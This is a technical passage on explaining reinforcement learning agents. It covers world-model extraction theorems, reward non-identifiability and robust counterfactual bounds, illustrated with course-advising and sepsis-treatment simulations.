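In another respect the problem is wider than the theorem, because it can arise without a tie between policies. Suppose the first action in $s_0$ earns an extra 0.5. Its Q-value is now 2.5, against 2 for the other action, so there is only one optimal policy. But if the first action led to $s_2$ and the second to $s_1$, every Q-value would be unchanged, because both states have a value of 2. An explanation that named the next state would therefore be true in only one of these two environments.

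Different states often have the same value in ordinary problems. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a maze with one goal, where the value of a square depends only on its distance from the goal. The Q-values show whether a move brings the agent closer, but not which of several equally distant squares it leads to.

Random outcomes add to the ambiguity. The course adviser's Q-value of 7.65 implies a frequency of 0.85 only if the only possible outcomes are finishing on time, worth 10, and not finishing, worth 0. If students can also finish a year late, worth 5, the same Q-value fits frequencies of 0.85 on time and none late, 0.75 on time and 0.20 late, or 0.70 on time and 0.30 late. The Q-value then shows only that the frequency of finishing on time is between 0.70 and 0.85.

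A separate transition model removes much of this difficulty. If the designer has a simulator, or someone has estimated the transition probabilities from records, one can run the agent's policy in that model and count how often it visits each state. These counts give the occupancy frequencies that Khan's method needs.

But they describe what happens when the policy runs in that model, which may differ from what the agent learned. Yau and colleagues list several causes of such a mismatch, including differences between the training and test environments, systematic biases in the learning method, and the way an agent reuses stored experience. To address this, they record expected future visits during training, in what they call a belief map.

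When the rewards are known, one can check a separate model against the agent's Q-values. If the true frequency of finishing is 0.65, the Bellman equation gives 5.85 for the recommended pair of courses, but the table holds 7.65, so the stored value does not come from the true frequency. A match would be weaker evidence, since many models can produce the same Q-value.

### What competence at many goals reveals

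Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a more positive result in *General agents contain world models*. If an agent takes a goal as input and is good enough at a wide range of goals with several steps, one can calculate the transition probabilities from its choices to within a known error. This holds however the agent was trained and whether or not it stores a model.

Each goal is a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine, step by step, or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence, and $n$ is the greatest depth at which the agent is competent. Competence with failure rate $\delta$ means that, for every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. If the best policy would succeed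 80% of the time, an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ must succeed at least 72% of the time.

The environment must have finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, and every state must be reachable from every other. The agent must observe the state fully and have a deterministic policy. For any transition with true probability $P$, the estimate $\hat{P}$ that one can extract from the policy then satisfies

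$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof extracts the estimate with a series of either-or queries. Suppose the course adviser is an agent of this kind and will recommend the same pair of courses to 20 more students. It meets its goal if it begins with action L and at most $k$ of the students finish, or if it begins with action R and more than $k$ finish. The first action has no effect on the students, so a competent adviser picks the action whose required outcome is more probable.

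Suppose the frequency of finishing is 0.85. With $k=16$, the probability that more than 16 students finish is 0.65, so the adviser begins with R. With $k=17$, the probability that at most 17 finish is 0.60, so the adviser begins with L. The adviser therefore switches at 17, and dividing 17 by the 20 students gives 0.85. In general, an optimal agent switches at the median number of successes, which is always close to the number of attempts multiplied by $P$.

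A higher failure rate makes the switching point less informative. With $\delta = 0.5$, the adviser may choose the less probable outcome if it is at least half as probable as the other. It could then switch anywhere from 16 to 18, giving an estimate between 0.80 and 0.90. With $\delta = 0.1$, it would still have to switch at 17.

Each attempt adds two sub-goals, one for taking the action in the right state and one for the outcome, and the first action adds one more. A depth of 51 therefore allows 25 attempts. With $n=51$ and $\delta=0.1$, the error bound for a transition with $P=0.5$ is 0.105. Since $P(1-P)$ is largest at $P=0.5$, no transition can have an error above 0.105.

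For a transition with $P=0.01$ the bound is 0.021, which is smaller in absolute terms but about twice the probability. If the true risk of a serious side effect were 1%, an explanation could be based on an estimate of zero or of 3%. To bring the bound down to 0.001, the agent would have to be competent at goals of depth 22,000. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that, for any finite depth, an agent can be competent without having learned some rare transitions.

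### Agents that pursue only immediate goals

The bound is uninformative when $n=1$, so Richens and colleagues prove a separate theorem for what they call myopic agents. A myopic agent is optimal at goals it must reach in its next step, but it may not be competent at goals that take more steps. Its policy is consistent with any value from 0 to 1 for each individual transition probability.

The proof uses environments where all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then optimal whatever the transition probabilities are, so any myopic policy is compatible with any probability for a given transition.

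The course example illustrates this result. A program that always recommends the pair with the best chance of an immediate result makes the same choice whether the two frequencies are 0.8 and 0.7 or 0.2 and 0.1. Its choice shows which frequency is higher, but the explanation "because 80% finish" would need another source. Many systems that recommend a single action at a time are probably closer to this case than to an agent that can plan for dozens of sub-goals.

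### The experiment, and whose model it recovers

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their extraction method in one randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes in each state. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour, and compared the extracted probabilities with the true ones.

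| Steps of experience | Mean error, depth 10 | Mean error, depth 50 | Mean error, depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to any of them. The average error was still low for agents with more experience, and it fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as they became competent at deeper goals.

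The agents in this experiment were model-based, and each estimated the transition probabilities explicitly and planned with them. The extraction method used only the agents' choices. The experiment shows that one can recover an explicit model from behaviour, but not that the method works on model-free agents, for which an explainer would need it most.

The table also suggests that the method recovers an agent's own estimates, including their errors. For agents with 500 steps of experience, deeper queries hardly reduced the error below 0.155, probably because the queries were already revealing the agents' estimates accurately and those estimates were poor.

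Richens and colleagues describe a version of the theorem that recovers the agent's own estimates, which are useful for a faithful explanation. If the agent is competent according to its own model, rather than in the real environment, the same queries recover that model with the same error bound. This version must assume that the agent has a model and acts consistently with it.

Suppose the adviser has learned a frequency of 0.85 when the true one is 0.65. It still switches at 17, so the queries return 0.85, which matches what the adviser learned but not the true frequency. One of its choices was that more than 16 of 20 students would finish, which happens only about 4% of the time at the true frequency. The adviser is therefore far from competent at this goal, but finding that out requires following real students or using a simulator known to be accurate, because the queries alone cannot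 distinguish a well-informed agent from a consistently misinformed one.

The theorem also does not show that an agent uses the recovered probabilities to make decisions. Richens and colleagues say their result proves that the information is present in the policy, but not that it has a specific use such as planning. The theorem is therefore not enough to support the explanation "It recommends this pair because it expects 85% to finish", which treats the probability as a reason for the recommendation.

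### Extensions from 2026

Several papers have since relaxed the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random. The failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that answers every either-or query by tossing a coin already achieves at least half the best possible success rate and reveals nothing. The error still shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, but the bound is looser. Cifuentes also shows that, for deterministic agents, simpler queries that offer only two sequences can make the error shrink faster, in proportion to $\log n / n$.

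Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, also allows random choices, and assumes a limit on the average shortfall across the queries instead of competence at every goal. This limits only the average error over all transitions, so the estimate for a particular transition that matters to an explanation could still be badly wrong. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) similarly assumes competence on average over a set of tasks, and recovers a partial model covering the actions available to the agent.

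The two papers on random choices seem to disagree about partial observability. Cifuentes proves that the queries still work when the agent cannot fully observe the state. Nayebi says that good performance in such environments does not generally reveal the transition probabilities, because different hidden dynamics can produce the same observable behaviour. Good performance does, however, require a memory that distinguishes histories with different predictions.

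The difference lies in how they define the goals. Cifuentes keeps goals that refer to the true states, so an agent may achieve one without being able to tell. After its first action, it can even act at random and still do as well as possible. Cifuentes calls this counterintuitive and points out that, if goals referred only to observations, an optimal agent might not need to know the transition probabilities. Goals that refer only to observations seem more realistic for medicine or education, where nobody can score a system on an unobserved state.

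Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object to the assumption of uniform competence. They prove that if a deterministic agent chooses its action from the current state and goal alone, and is not optimal, it will exceed any given failure rate below 1 on some sufficiently deep goal. They therefore certify one transition at a time, using goals whose best possible success rate depends only on that transition. For a certified transition and $m$ attempts, with $\delta$ below one half, the error is at most

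$$\frac{1}{2(m+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,P(1-P)$$

The following table compares the bounds for 25 attempts and a failure rate of 0.1.

| Guarantee | $P=0.5$ | $P=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic agent, competent at all goals | 0.105 | 0.021 |
| Agent that may choose at random | 0.189 | 0.087 |
| Single certified transition | 0.055 | 0.025 |

Certification roughly halves the bound for the common transition but does not help with the rare one. Certifying a transition also requires its true probability or a very good estimate of it, so one can use the method to audit an agent in a simulator but not to find an unknown probability.

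In simulated environments, Lu, Wu and colleagues found that the error for certified transitions fell as the goals became deeper, while the error for uncertified transitions stayed high. They also built a 625-state maze with a key and a door at certified transitions and a pen and paper at uncertified ones. The agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door, but often got stuck in loops on the way to the pen and paper.

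They also prove that if an agent performs poorly on a set of goals, one can construct different transition probabilities under which the same behaviour would be nearly optimal. An explainer who assumes the agent is competent and fits a model to its choices might therefore produce a coherent justification for a mistake.

### Why the negative and positive results are compatible

Yau and colleagues' theorem concerns Q-values for one reward function. Each Q-value gives one equation about the states that might follow, and many models can satisfy it. The either-or queries instead use an agent's behaviour across many goals, each of which adds a constraint. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) makes the same point about models that agree on values. Adding more policies or value functions narrows the set of possible models until only the true one remains.

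In the example with three outcomes, suppose the adviser has also learned values for a second reward function, which gives 1 to every student who finishes, on time or late. If the expected value under this reward is 0.95, the frequencies of finishing on time and late must add up to 0.95. Combined with the earlier equation, this leaves only one solution, 0.75 on time and 0.20 late.

Letcher and colleagues generalize this argument. When the environment is deterministic and has finitely many states, Q-values for one reward function are enough to tell where each action leads, provided that no two states happen to have the same value. In the example from Yau and colleagues, if the best reward in $s_2$ were 2.1 instead of 2, the Q-values in $s_0$ would show which action leads where. When outcomes are random, their guarantee requires at least as many suitably different goals as there are states.

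Their extraction method, P-learning, starts with a guess at the transition probabilities and adjusts it until it fits the agent's Q-values as closely as possible. In simulated four-room mazes with deterministic moves, one goal was enough to recover the probabilities almost perfectly. The method needed 4 goals with random wind and 20 with random teleportation. Four goals were also enough to recover accurate dynamics for a simulated robot arm, which has infinitely many states.

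If there are too few goals, the recovered model depends partly on the initial guess chosen by whoever ran the extraction. An explanation could then present part of that guess as something the agent had learned. If the Q-values are wrong, the recovered model will be wrong too, although it may still match what those values imply.

The positive results would not help with most of the advisers discussed so far. The Waterloo program has one reward function, and nobody can give it a different goal, such as at most 16 graduates out of 20. A designer could train an agent on extra goals to make it easier to explain, but the agent would need enough experience to become competent at them.

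### Many reward functions fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour, faces a similar problem. Even when the optimal policy is fully known, many reward functions are usually consistent with it. For example, multiplying every reward by a positive number, such as 3, doesn't change which action is best.

A less obvious case is potential shaping, which Ng and colleagues introduced. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) defines it as follows. Choose any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward to

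$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

This leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every MDP, because the added terms cancel along each trajectory, except for a constant that depends only on the starting state.

Suppose a student has two terms left, and the only reward is 10 for finishing at the end of the second. Let $\Phi$ be 5 at the halfway point and 0 everywhere else, with a discount factor of 0.9. The new reward function gives 4.5 for reaching the halfway point, 5 for finishing from there, and −5 for dropping out from there. A student who finishes still earns 9, since 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 equals 0.9 × 10, and one who drops out halfway still earns 0.

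Programs with the first and second reward functions would give every student the same advice, so nobody could tell them apart by watching what they recommend. "Because it values reaching the halfway point" would be a natural explanation for the second program's advice but a false one for the first's.

The 2022 paper also describes a transformation called S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible next states while keeping the average for each action the same. If 85% of students finish, a reward of 10 for each student who finishes has the same expected value as a reward of 8.5 for every recommendation of the pair. Yet a program given the first reward seems to value degrees, while one given the second seems to value recommending particular courses. The two rewards are equivalent only if the completion rate is 85%. At 65%, the first would average 6.5 per recommendation and the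 second would still be 8.5, so an error in the transition model can also lead to an error about what the agent values.

When neither the rewards nor the transition probabilities are known, each can compensate for the other. The Q-value of 7.65 fits a frequency of 0.85 and a reward of 10 for the degree as well as it fits a frequency of 0.65 and a reward of about 13.1. A high estimated probability of success and a high reward for success are then competing explanations of the same Q-value. If the Q-values and the transition model are both known, the Bellman equation gives the average reward for each action, but not how that reward is divided among the possible outcomes.

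Some statements about values remain true after these changes. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that potential shaping and positive scaling together correspond exactly to multiplying the total return by a positive number and adding a constant. They therefore preserve comparisons between complete courses of events that begin in the same state. In the two-term example, the agent ranks finishing the degree above dropping out halfway under both reward functions, but it values the halfway point at 4.5 under only one of them.

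However, an optimal policy alone may not settle even such comparisons. In the earlier choice between courses A and B, A was better whenever a light term was worth less than 10. Someone who saw only the recommendation could not tell whether the program assigned light terms a high, zero or negative value.

If a designer wrote the reward function, an explanation can quote it, but should distinguish the designer's aims from any bonuses added to speed up learning. If someone inferred the rewards from behaviour, the explanation "because it values X" is justified only when X has value under every reward function that fits the behaviour. Observing the agent in more environments can rule out some of these functions. Richens and colleagues note that determining the rewards fully requires optimal policies from several environments, just as, in their own result, determining the transition probabilities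 requires optimal policies for several goals.

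## Counterfactual explanations from an estimated model: proofs and tests

People often want an explanation after something has gone wrong. A student who took courses on the program's advice and did not finish may ask whether another choice would have led to a degree. For an episode with many steps, such as a course of treatment, a counterfactual explanation identifies which different actions would have changed the outcome. It describes the episode and the environment, not the agent's reasoning, so one can give it for any agent or human decision-maker without knowing how they chose their actions. But no record can confirm it directly, because it is a claim about events that did not happen.

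### Why transition probabilities are not enough

In the earlier example with two pairs of courses, suppose that the frequencies of finishing, 0.8 for A and 0.7 for B, are exact. A student who took B and did not finish would not necessarily have had an 80% chance of finishing with A. The 0.8 is the frequency among all students who start from the same position, and this student is already known to have failed to finish with B. How much this changes the chance depends on why students fail to finish.

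Here are two possible populations of ten students:

| | Would finish with either pair | Only with A | Only with B | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Population 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

In both populations, eight students would finish with A and seven with B, so both fit the transition probabilities exactly. Three students in each would not finish with B. In population 1, one of those three would have finished with A, so the chance that A would have changed the outcome is one third. In population 2, all three would have finished with A. Even a very large randomised trial could not distinguish the populations, because each student takes only one pair.

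A structural causal model makes an assumption about the population explicit. For an MDP, it consists of an equation for the next state,

$$S_{t+1} = f(S_t, A_t, U_t)$$

where the hidden noise variable $U_t$ covers everything else that influences the result. In the example, $U_t$ is the column of the table that the student belongs to. Once the state, the action and $U_t$ are fixed, nothing random remains.

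To answer a counterfactual question, we first use the recorded outcome to update the probabilities of $U_t$, which here rules out every student who would finish with B. We then replace the action and compute the next state with the updated probabilities. Repeating this for every step of a recorded episode gives a counterfactual MDP with separate transition probabilities for each step. At each step of this MDP, taking the recorded action in the recorded state must lead to the recorded result.

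The choice between populations 1 and 2 involves what Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti call causal uncertainty. It differs from the two kinds of uncertainty described earlier because it is not randomness in the environment and more experience of the same sort does not reduce it.

### Assuming one causal model

The usual solution has been to assume a particular causal model. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, proposed the one that most later work on MDPs adopted. They began with an example of how an arbitrary choice of model can go wrong. An action has four possible outcomes with probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, and outcome 2 occurs. A different action would have changed the probabilities to 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. One causal model that fits these probabilities implies that the other action would certainly have led to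 outcome 3, and another implies outcome 4. Outcome 3 is a strange answer because the other action makes it less probable and leaves outcome 2 as probable as before.

To exclude such answers, Oberst and Sontag introduced a condition called counterfactual stability. If outcome $i$ occurred, the counterfactual outcome can be a different outcome $j$ only if changing the action multiplies the probability of $j$ by a larger factor than that of $i$. In their example, outcome 2 occurred and the factors are 1 for outcome 2, 0.83 for outcome 3 and 2.5 for outcome 4, so the counterfactual outcome can be 2 or 4 but not 3.

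Their Gumbel-max model satisfies this condition. For each possible next state, it draws a random number from a Gumbel distribution, which is bell-shaped but lopsided, and adds it to the logarithm of that state's probability. It then moves to the state with the largest sum. To compute a counterfactual, one samples random numbers consistent with the recorded outcome and adds them to the log-probabilities for the other action. Oberst and Sontag state that data cannot distinguish this mechanism from any other that gives the same transition probabilities.

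With only two outcomes, stability implies that anyone who would finish with the worse pair of courses would also finish with the better one. This is population 1, so under Gumbel-max there is a one-third chance that the student would have finished with A.

That answer depends on how the designer describes the states. A real adviser's state would also record which courses the student took, so "did not finish, took B" and "did not finish, took A" would be different states. The random numbers for A's outcomes would then be unrelated to those for B's, and the recorded outcome would give no information about what would have happened with the other course. Gumbel-max would give 0.8 instead of one third, although nothing about the students has changed.

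In *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021) used Gumbel-max to generate explanations. Given a recorded episode, they look among the alternatives that change at most $k$ actions for the one with the best expected outcome. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step. In each state it compares the recorded action with the best alternative, which uses up one of the remaining changes. It produces a policy rather than a single sequence, because events remain random once the episode departs from the record. One episode can therefore have several explanations, and in simulations their number grew rapidly with $k$ when the environment was very random. The literature is still small, and Saulières counts six works that compare an agent's sequence of actions with a counterfactual one.

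Tsirtsis and colleagues applied the method to data from 73 patients who had received cognitive behavioural therapy for depression in a clinical trial. The records contained the theme of each weekly session and a severity score, which the researchers grouped into five levels. For each combination of level and theme, they updated a prior with the observed transitions and treated the mean of the resulting distribution as exact. Each patient had at most 20 sessions, so there were at most 1,387 transitions for 55 combinations, or an average of no more than about 25 each. The proof in the course example failed with a similar number, 20 students per action.

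For most patients, changing up to three themes improved the expected outcome only modestly. The gain exceeded 3% for a fifth of patients. One patient's gain was 9.5%, and the explanation consistently replaced some of that patient's sessions of cognitive restructuring with behavioural activation, especially around the time the depression began to worsen. A psychologist who had worked on the trial found this sensible, because restructuring is hard to apply when symptoms are severe. Her judgement supports the suggestion as general practice, but she could not know whether this patient would have improved. The algorithm can always keep the recorded actions, so the estimated gains could hardly have been negative. Choosing the best of many noisy estimates also tends to exaggerate the benefit. Tsirtsis and colleagues warn that the explanations' usefulness depends crucially on the causal model.

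### Bounds over all compatible causal models

Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, calculate the lowest and highest counterfactual probabilities that any compatible causal model allows, rather than choosing one model. They assume the transition probabilities are known.

They build on a general method by Zhang and colleagues, which treats each value of the noise variable as a list of where every action would lead from every state. The four columns of the student table are such lists for one state, two actions and two outcomes. A causal model then assigns a probability to each list, and an optimiser can search for the probabilities that make a counterfactual as likely or as unlikely as possible while reproducing the MDP. But the number of lists grows very quickly, and a grid with 16 squares and four moves already has about $10^{77}$.

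Lally and colleagues proved that for MDPs the search reduces to short formulas. Let $q$ be the probability of the outcome that occurred, and $p$ the ordinary probability of the outcome of interest under the other action. Without further assumptions, the counterfactual probability $\tilde{p}$ satisfies

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{p-(1-q)}{q}\right) \le \tilde{p} \le \min\left(1,\ \frac{p}{q}\right)$$

For the student, $q$ is 0.3 and $p$ is 0.8, so the range is from one third to 1. Of all students, 80% would finish with A and 70% with B, so at least 10% would finish with A but not with B. These students are at least a third of the 30% who would not finish with B, which gives the lower end of the range.

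Such ranges are often too wide to be useful, especially over many steps. Lally and colleagues give a small example with three states and one action. From state 0, the process moves to states 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and in the observed step it moved to state 1. From state 1, the ordinary probabilities of moving to states 0 and 2 are 0.4 and 0.6. If the process had been in state 1 at the observed step, the formula gives a range of 0 to 1 for the counterfactual probability of each move. Adding counterfactual stability does not narrow these ranges, while Gumbel-max gives single values of 0.35 and 0.65.

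They therefore add an assumption, counterfactual monotonicity. In the counterfactual, the outcome that occurred cannot be less probable than it ordinarily is, and an outcome that was possible but did not occur cannot be more probable. In the three-state example, the probabilities of states 0 and 2 can therefore be at most 0.4 and 0.6. Since they must add up to 1, they equal these limits.

The bounds therefore cover all compatible causal models that satisfy both assumptions, and in this example they exclude Gumbel-max. Lally and colleagues argue that monotonicity is plausible because observing neither state 0 nor state 2 gives no reason to raise the probability of either, but monotonicity cannot be tested with data. They also provide formulas that drop one or both assumptions, for experts who reject them.

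For the student, monotonicity lowers the top of the range from 1 to 0.8, because the student could have finished with B but did not. It does not narrow the range to one third alone, because Lally and colleagues apply stability only to the outcome that occurred, whereas Oberst and Sontag's definition covers every outcome that could have occurred. If the states record which courses the student took, A and B lead to no states in common, so neither assumption has any effect and the range is again one third to 1. The lower end, unlike the Gumbel-max answer, is the same whether or not the states record courses.

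In five simulated environments, Lally and colleagues compared policies built from these bounds with policies built from Gumbel-max, rating each by its worst result under any causal model within the bounds. Averaged over 100 recorded paths, their policies scored higher in all five, for example 1,660 against −85 in a simulation of sepsis treatment. But their policies were cautious, and for a simulated sepsis patient with a catastrophic outcome, the Gumbel-max policy did better on average. In a very random grid, the policy built from the bounds repeated the recorded actions whenever the bounds did not guarantee an improvement, so an explanation based on it would then contain no suggestion.

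### When the transition probabilities are estimates

All of this assumes exact transition probabilities. Lally and colleagues left estimated probabilities to future work, then addressed them in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*. That paper comes closest so far to answering the question Khan, Poupart and Black raised in 2011, although it concerns a different kind of explanation.

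The method counts how often each action in each state led to each next state in recorded trajectories. For every transition probability, it then calculates a Clopper–Pearson interval, the exact binomial interval used earlier for the course example. All the intervals must contain the true probabilities at once, so the method divides the permitted error evenly among them. With an overall confidence of 90% and 100 uncertain transitions, each interval needs a confidence of 99.9%. Together, the intervals form an interval MDP.

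For each step of the recorded episode, the method then finds the lowest and highest counterfactual probabilities that any MDP within the intervals and any compatible causal model allow. When the two actions lead to different states, the formula has the same form as before:

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{p_{\text{low}}-(1-q_{\text{low}})}{q_{\text{low}}}\right) \le \tilde{p} \le \min\left(1,\ \frac{p_{\text{high}}}{q_{\text{low}}}\right)$$

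Both ends use the lowest possible value of $q$. If the recorded outcome is rare, the people it happened to are a small group and may differ greatly from everyone else.

The student's case is easy to compute by hand. Suppose that 1,600 of 2,000 earlier students finished with A and 1,400 of 2,000 with B. The 95% interval for finishing with A starts at 0.782, and the one for not finishing with B starts at 0.280. Together the two intervals hold with at least 90% confidence. The lower bound is

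$$\frac{0.782-(1-0.280)}{0.280} = \frac{0.062}{0.280} \approx 0.22$$

and the upper bound is 1. With exact probabilities the lower bound was 0.33, so sampling error has reduced the guaranteed chance by about a third. With 16 of 20 and 14 of 20 students, the lower bound is 0, and the range of 0 to 1 is no help to the student.

The lower bound is above zero only when the lowest plausible frequency for A exceeds the highest plausible frequency for B. With these proportions, that takes a little over 300 students per pair. So in this example, until there is enough data to establish that A is better for students in general, one cannot guarantee that A would have given this student any chance.

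The counterfactual bounds keep the full confidence level of the intervals. For every MDP within the intervals, the bounds contain the counterfactual probabilities of every compatible causal model. They can therefore miss a true counterfactual probability only if the true MDP lies outside the intervals, which happens with a probability of at most 10%. This 10% accounts only for sampling error, not for the chance that stability or monotonicity is false.

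The last step looks for the explanation itself. Someone chooses a threshold $\lambda$ for the total reward that would count as a better outcome. A minimal robust counterfactual intervention is a policy that changes as few of the recorded actions as possible and still has an expected reward of at least $\lambda$ in the worst case. The method finds it by pessimistic value iteration, which works backwards from the end of the episode and keeps track of the number $k$ of changes still available:

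$$V(s,t,k) = \max_{a}\ \min_{\tilde{P}_t}\ \Big[R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \tilde{P}_t(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s',t+1,k')\Big]$$

Here $k'$ equals $k$ if $a$ is the recorded action and $k-1$ if it is not. When $k$ is 0, only the recorded action is allowed. The minimum uses the least favourable probabilities within the bounds, much as in the worst-case test for minimal sufficient explanations. The answer is the smallest $k$ for which the value at the start reaches $\lambda$.

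Suppose finishing is worth 10, a light term is worth nothing, and $\lambda$ is 3. With exact probabilities, switching from B to A guarantees an expected reward of 3.3, so the explanation is that this one change would have been enough. With probabilities estimated from 2,000 students per pair, the switch guarantees only 2.2, and no explanation exists at the threshold of 3. Even with exact probabilities, "enough" means only that the expected reward would have reached 3, and the student might still have had just a one-third chance of finishing.

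### Tests in simulated environments

Because the researchers knew the true transition probabilities, they could check the bounds. Their main test used GridWorld, a grid of 16 squares in which an agent tries to reach a goal and avoid a hazard. The goal gives a reward of 100, the hazard gives a reward of -100, and getting closer to the goal gives smaller rewards. The agent moves in its chosen direction 90% of the time. The researchers recorded 100 paths of a mediocre policy and bounded the reward that a better policy would have received in each. The better policy's true expected reward is 333.

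| Source of the transition probabilities | Average lower bound | Average upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 simulated paths | 183 | 398 |
| 100,000 simulated paths | 228 | 392 |
| 1,000,000 simulated paths | 241 | 389 |
| Exact model | 249 | 387 |

All the ranges contain 333, and they approach the exact range as the data increase. The exact range is 138 wide, compared with 215 for 10,000 paths, so nearly two thirds of the uncertainty at 10,000 paths is causal and could not be removed by more data of this kind.

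This test checks averages, so it cannot show whether the counterfactual for any single path is right. In the student example, both populations give the correct frequency of 0.8 for A, averaged over everyone who took B, but they disagree completely about those who did not finish. Gumbel-max passed the same type of test in the earlier paper for this reason. The bounds for individual paths depend on the proof and its assumptions.

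In another test, the researchers derived policies from 100,000 simulated paths and calculated each policy's worst expected reward under the exact bounds. The policies could change all but one of the recorded actions. The Gumbel-max version also used intervals for the transition probabilities, so it differed only in assuming a single causal model.

| Environment | Exact model | Estimated model | Estimated model with Gumbel-max |
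|---|---|---|---|
| GridWorld, 90% reliable moves | 283 | 283 | 227 |
| GridWorld, 40% reliable moves | −21.1 | −21.9 | −56.6 |
| Frozen Lake | 34.7 | 34.6 | −4.8 |
| Aircraft | −11.1 | −24.6 | −78.3 |

Frozen Lake is another 16-square grid, with holes to avoid, and in Aircraft the agent must steer past another plane. The policy in the first column maximises the worst case by definition, so no other policy could beat it. The comparison also favours methods that try to maximise the worst case, but the sizes of the gaps are still informative. Estimating the probabilities barely lowered the worst-case result in the three grid tasks, while committing to Gumbel-max lowered it considerably. In Aircraft, estimation noticeably lowered the result too, and results varied widely between paths, with standard deviations above 300.

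The researchers left the simulated sepsis task out of this comparison because Gumbel-max took too long to compute. The reward their method could guarantee on that task was slightly lower than with the exact model, as it was in Aircraft. Both tasks have many more states, so each interval must be wider to keep the overall confidence at 90%. Wider intervals may lead the explanations to suggest more changes than necessary. For one simulated patient with a catastrophic outcome, deaths fell and recoveries rose as the method was allowed to change more of the treatments.

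Gumbel-max explanations often had the opposite fault of suggesting too few changes, particularly in Aircraft and the more reliable GridWorld. Such an explanation could lead a designer to blame one action when correcting it alone would not have been enough.

The number of changes needed, and the action identified as the cause of the failure, also depend on whether a better outcome means avoiding a hazard or reaching the goal. In one GridWorld path that ended in the hazard, the policy with one change altered the second move and went back towards the start. This avoided the hazard on most counterfactual paths but never reached the goal. With two changes, the policy instead corrected the move that had led into the hazard, and over 60% of the counterfactual paths reached the goal.

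All these tests used far more data than most systems that advise people would have. The smallest sample was 10,000 paths through a grid of 16 squares, while the therapy study had 73 patients. The method would still be valid with so little data, but its bounds might often be too wide to yield an explanation.

### Conditions for the guarantee

The method requires a finite set of states, a reward function that someone supplies, and advance knowledge of which transitions are possible, though the researchers mention a variant that infers the possible transitions from the data. If the rewards are wrong, the method will find the fewest changes that lead to the wrong goal. In the tests, the researchers gave every possible transition a minimum probability of 0.01, or 0.0001 for sepsis, where the smallest true probability is about that size. With real records, nobody would know what minimum to choose.

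The bounds can also combine incompatible models. Value iteration picks the worst probability separately for each step, state and action, so it may treat an outcome as rare at one step and common at another, although no single MDP allows both. The guarantee remains valid but is more pessimistic than the evidence justifies. Lally and colleagues proved that this problem does not arise when the transition probabilities are known.

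Hidden confounders are a more serious problem because they can make the guarantee false. These are variables that influence both the recorded actions and the outcomes but are missing from the model. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* leaves this case to future work.

A simulation by Oberst and Sontag shows how counterfactuals from an estimated model can mislead. They generated records of 1,000 sepsis patients under a near-optimal treatment policy that took diabetes and glucose levels into account. They then hid both variables, estimated an MDP from the remaining data and computed a new policy from it. The new policy scored higher than the original under standard evaluation methods and in the Gumbel-max counterfactuals, but it did worse in the simulator. About 10% of all the patients had died but, according to the counterfactuals,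 would most likely have lived under the new policy.

For one of these patients, the new policy would have stopped treatment while glucose was dangerously low, and all five sampled counterfactuals ended in a prompt discharge. The model had learned that patients usually go home when their other vital signs are normal and treatment stops. It could not represent the exceptions, because it had no glucose variable. More records would have narrowed the intervals around the same misleading frequencies. As a safeguard, Oberst and Sontag propose that a doctor compare such counterfactuals with the patient's full chart, where the low glucose would be visible.

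## Simulation experiments: explanations built from a learned model

Bounds on counterfactuals require counts of how often each action led to each result, but most methods for explaining reinforcement learning agents use less information. They learn a single model, either of the environment or of the future that the agent's values imply, and explain the agent's choice as if this model were exact. In a simulator, researchers can check such an explanation against both what the agent has learned and the environment itself, but many have done only one of these checks.

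### Recording the expected future during training

The belief maps of Yau and colleagues record the future states that Q-values alone do not generally reveal. For each action $a$ in each state $s$, the program keeps a map $\mathbf{H}(s,a)$, a table with one entry for every state-action pair that might follow. Whenever Q-learning updates $Q(s,a)$, the program also updates the map:

$$\mathbf{H}(s,a) \leftarrow \mathbf{H}(s,a) + \alpha\,\big(\mathbf{1}_{s,a} + \gamma\,\mathbf{H}(s',a^*) - \mathbf{H}(s,a)\big)$$

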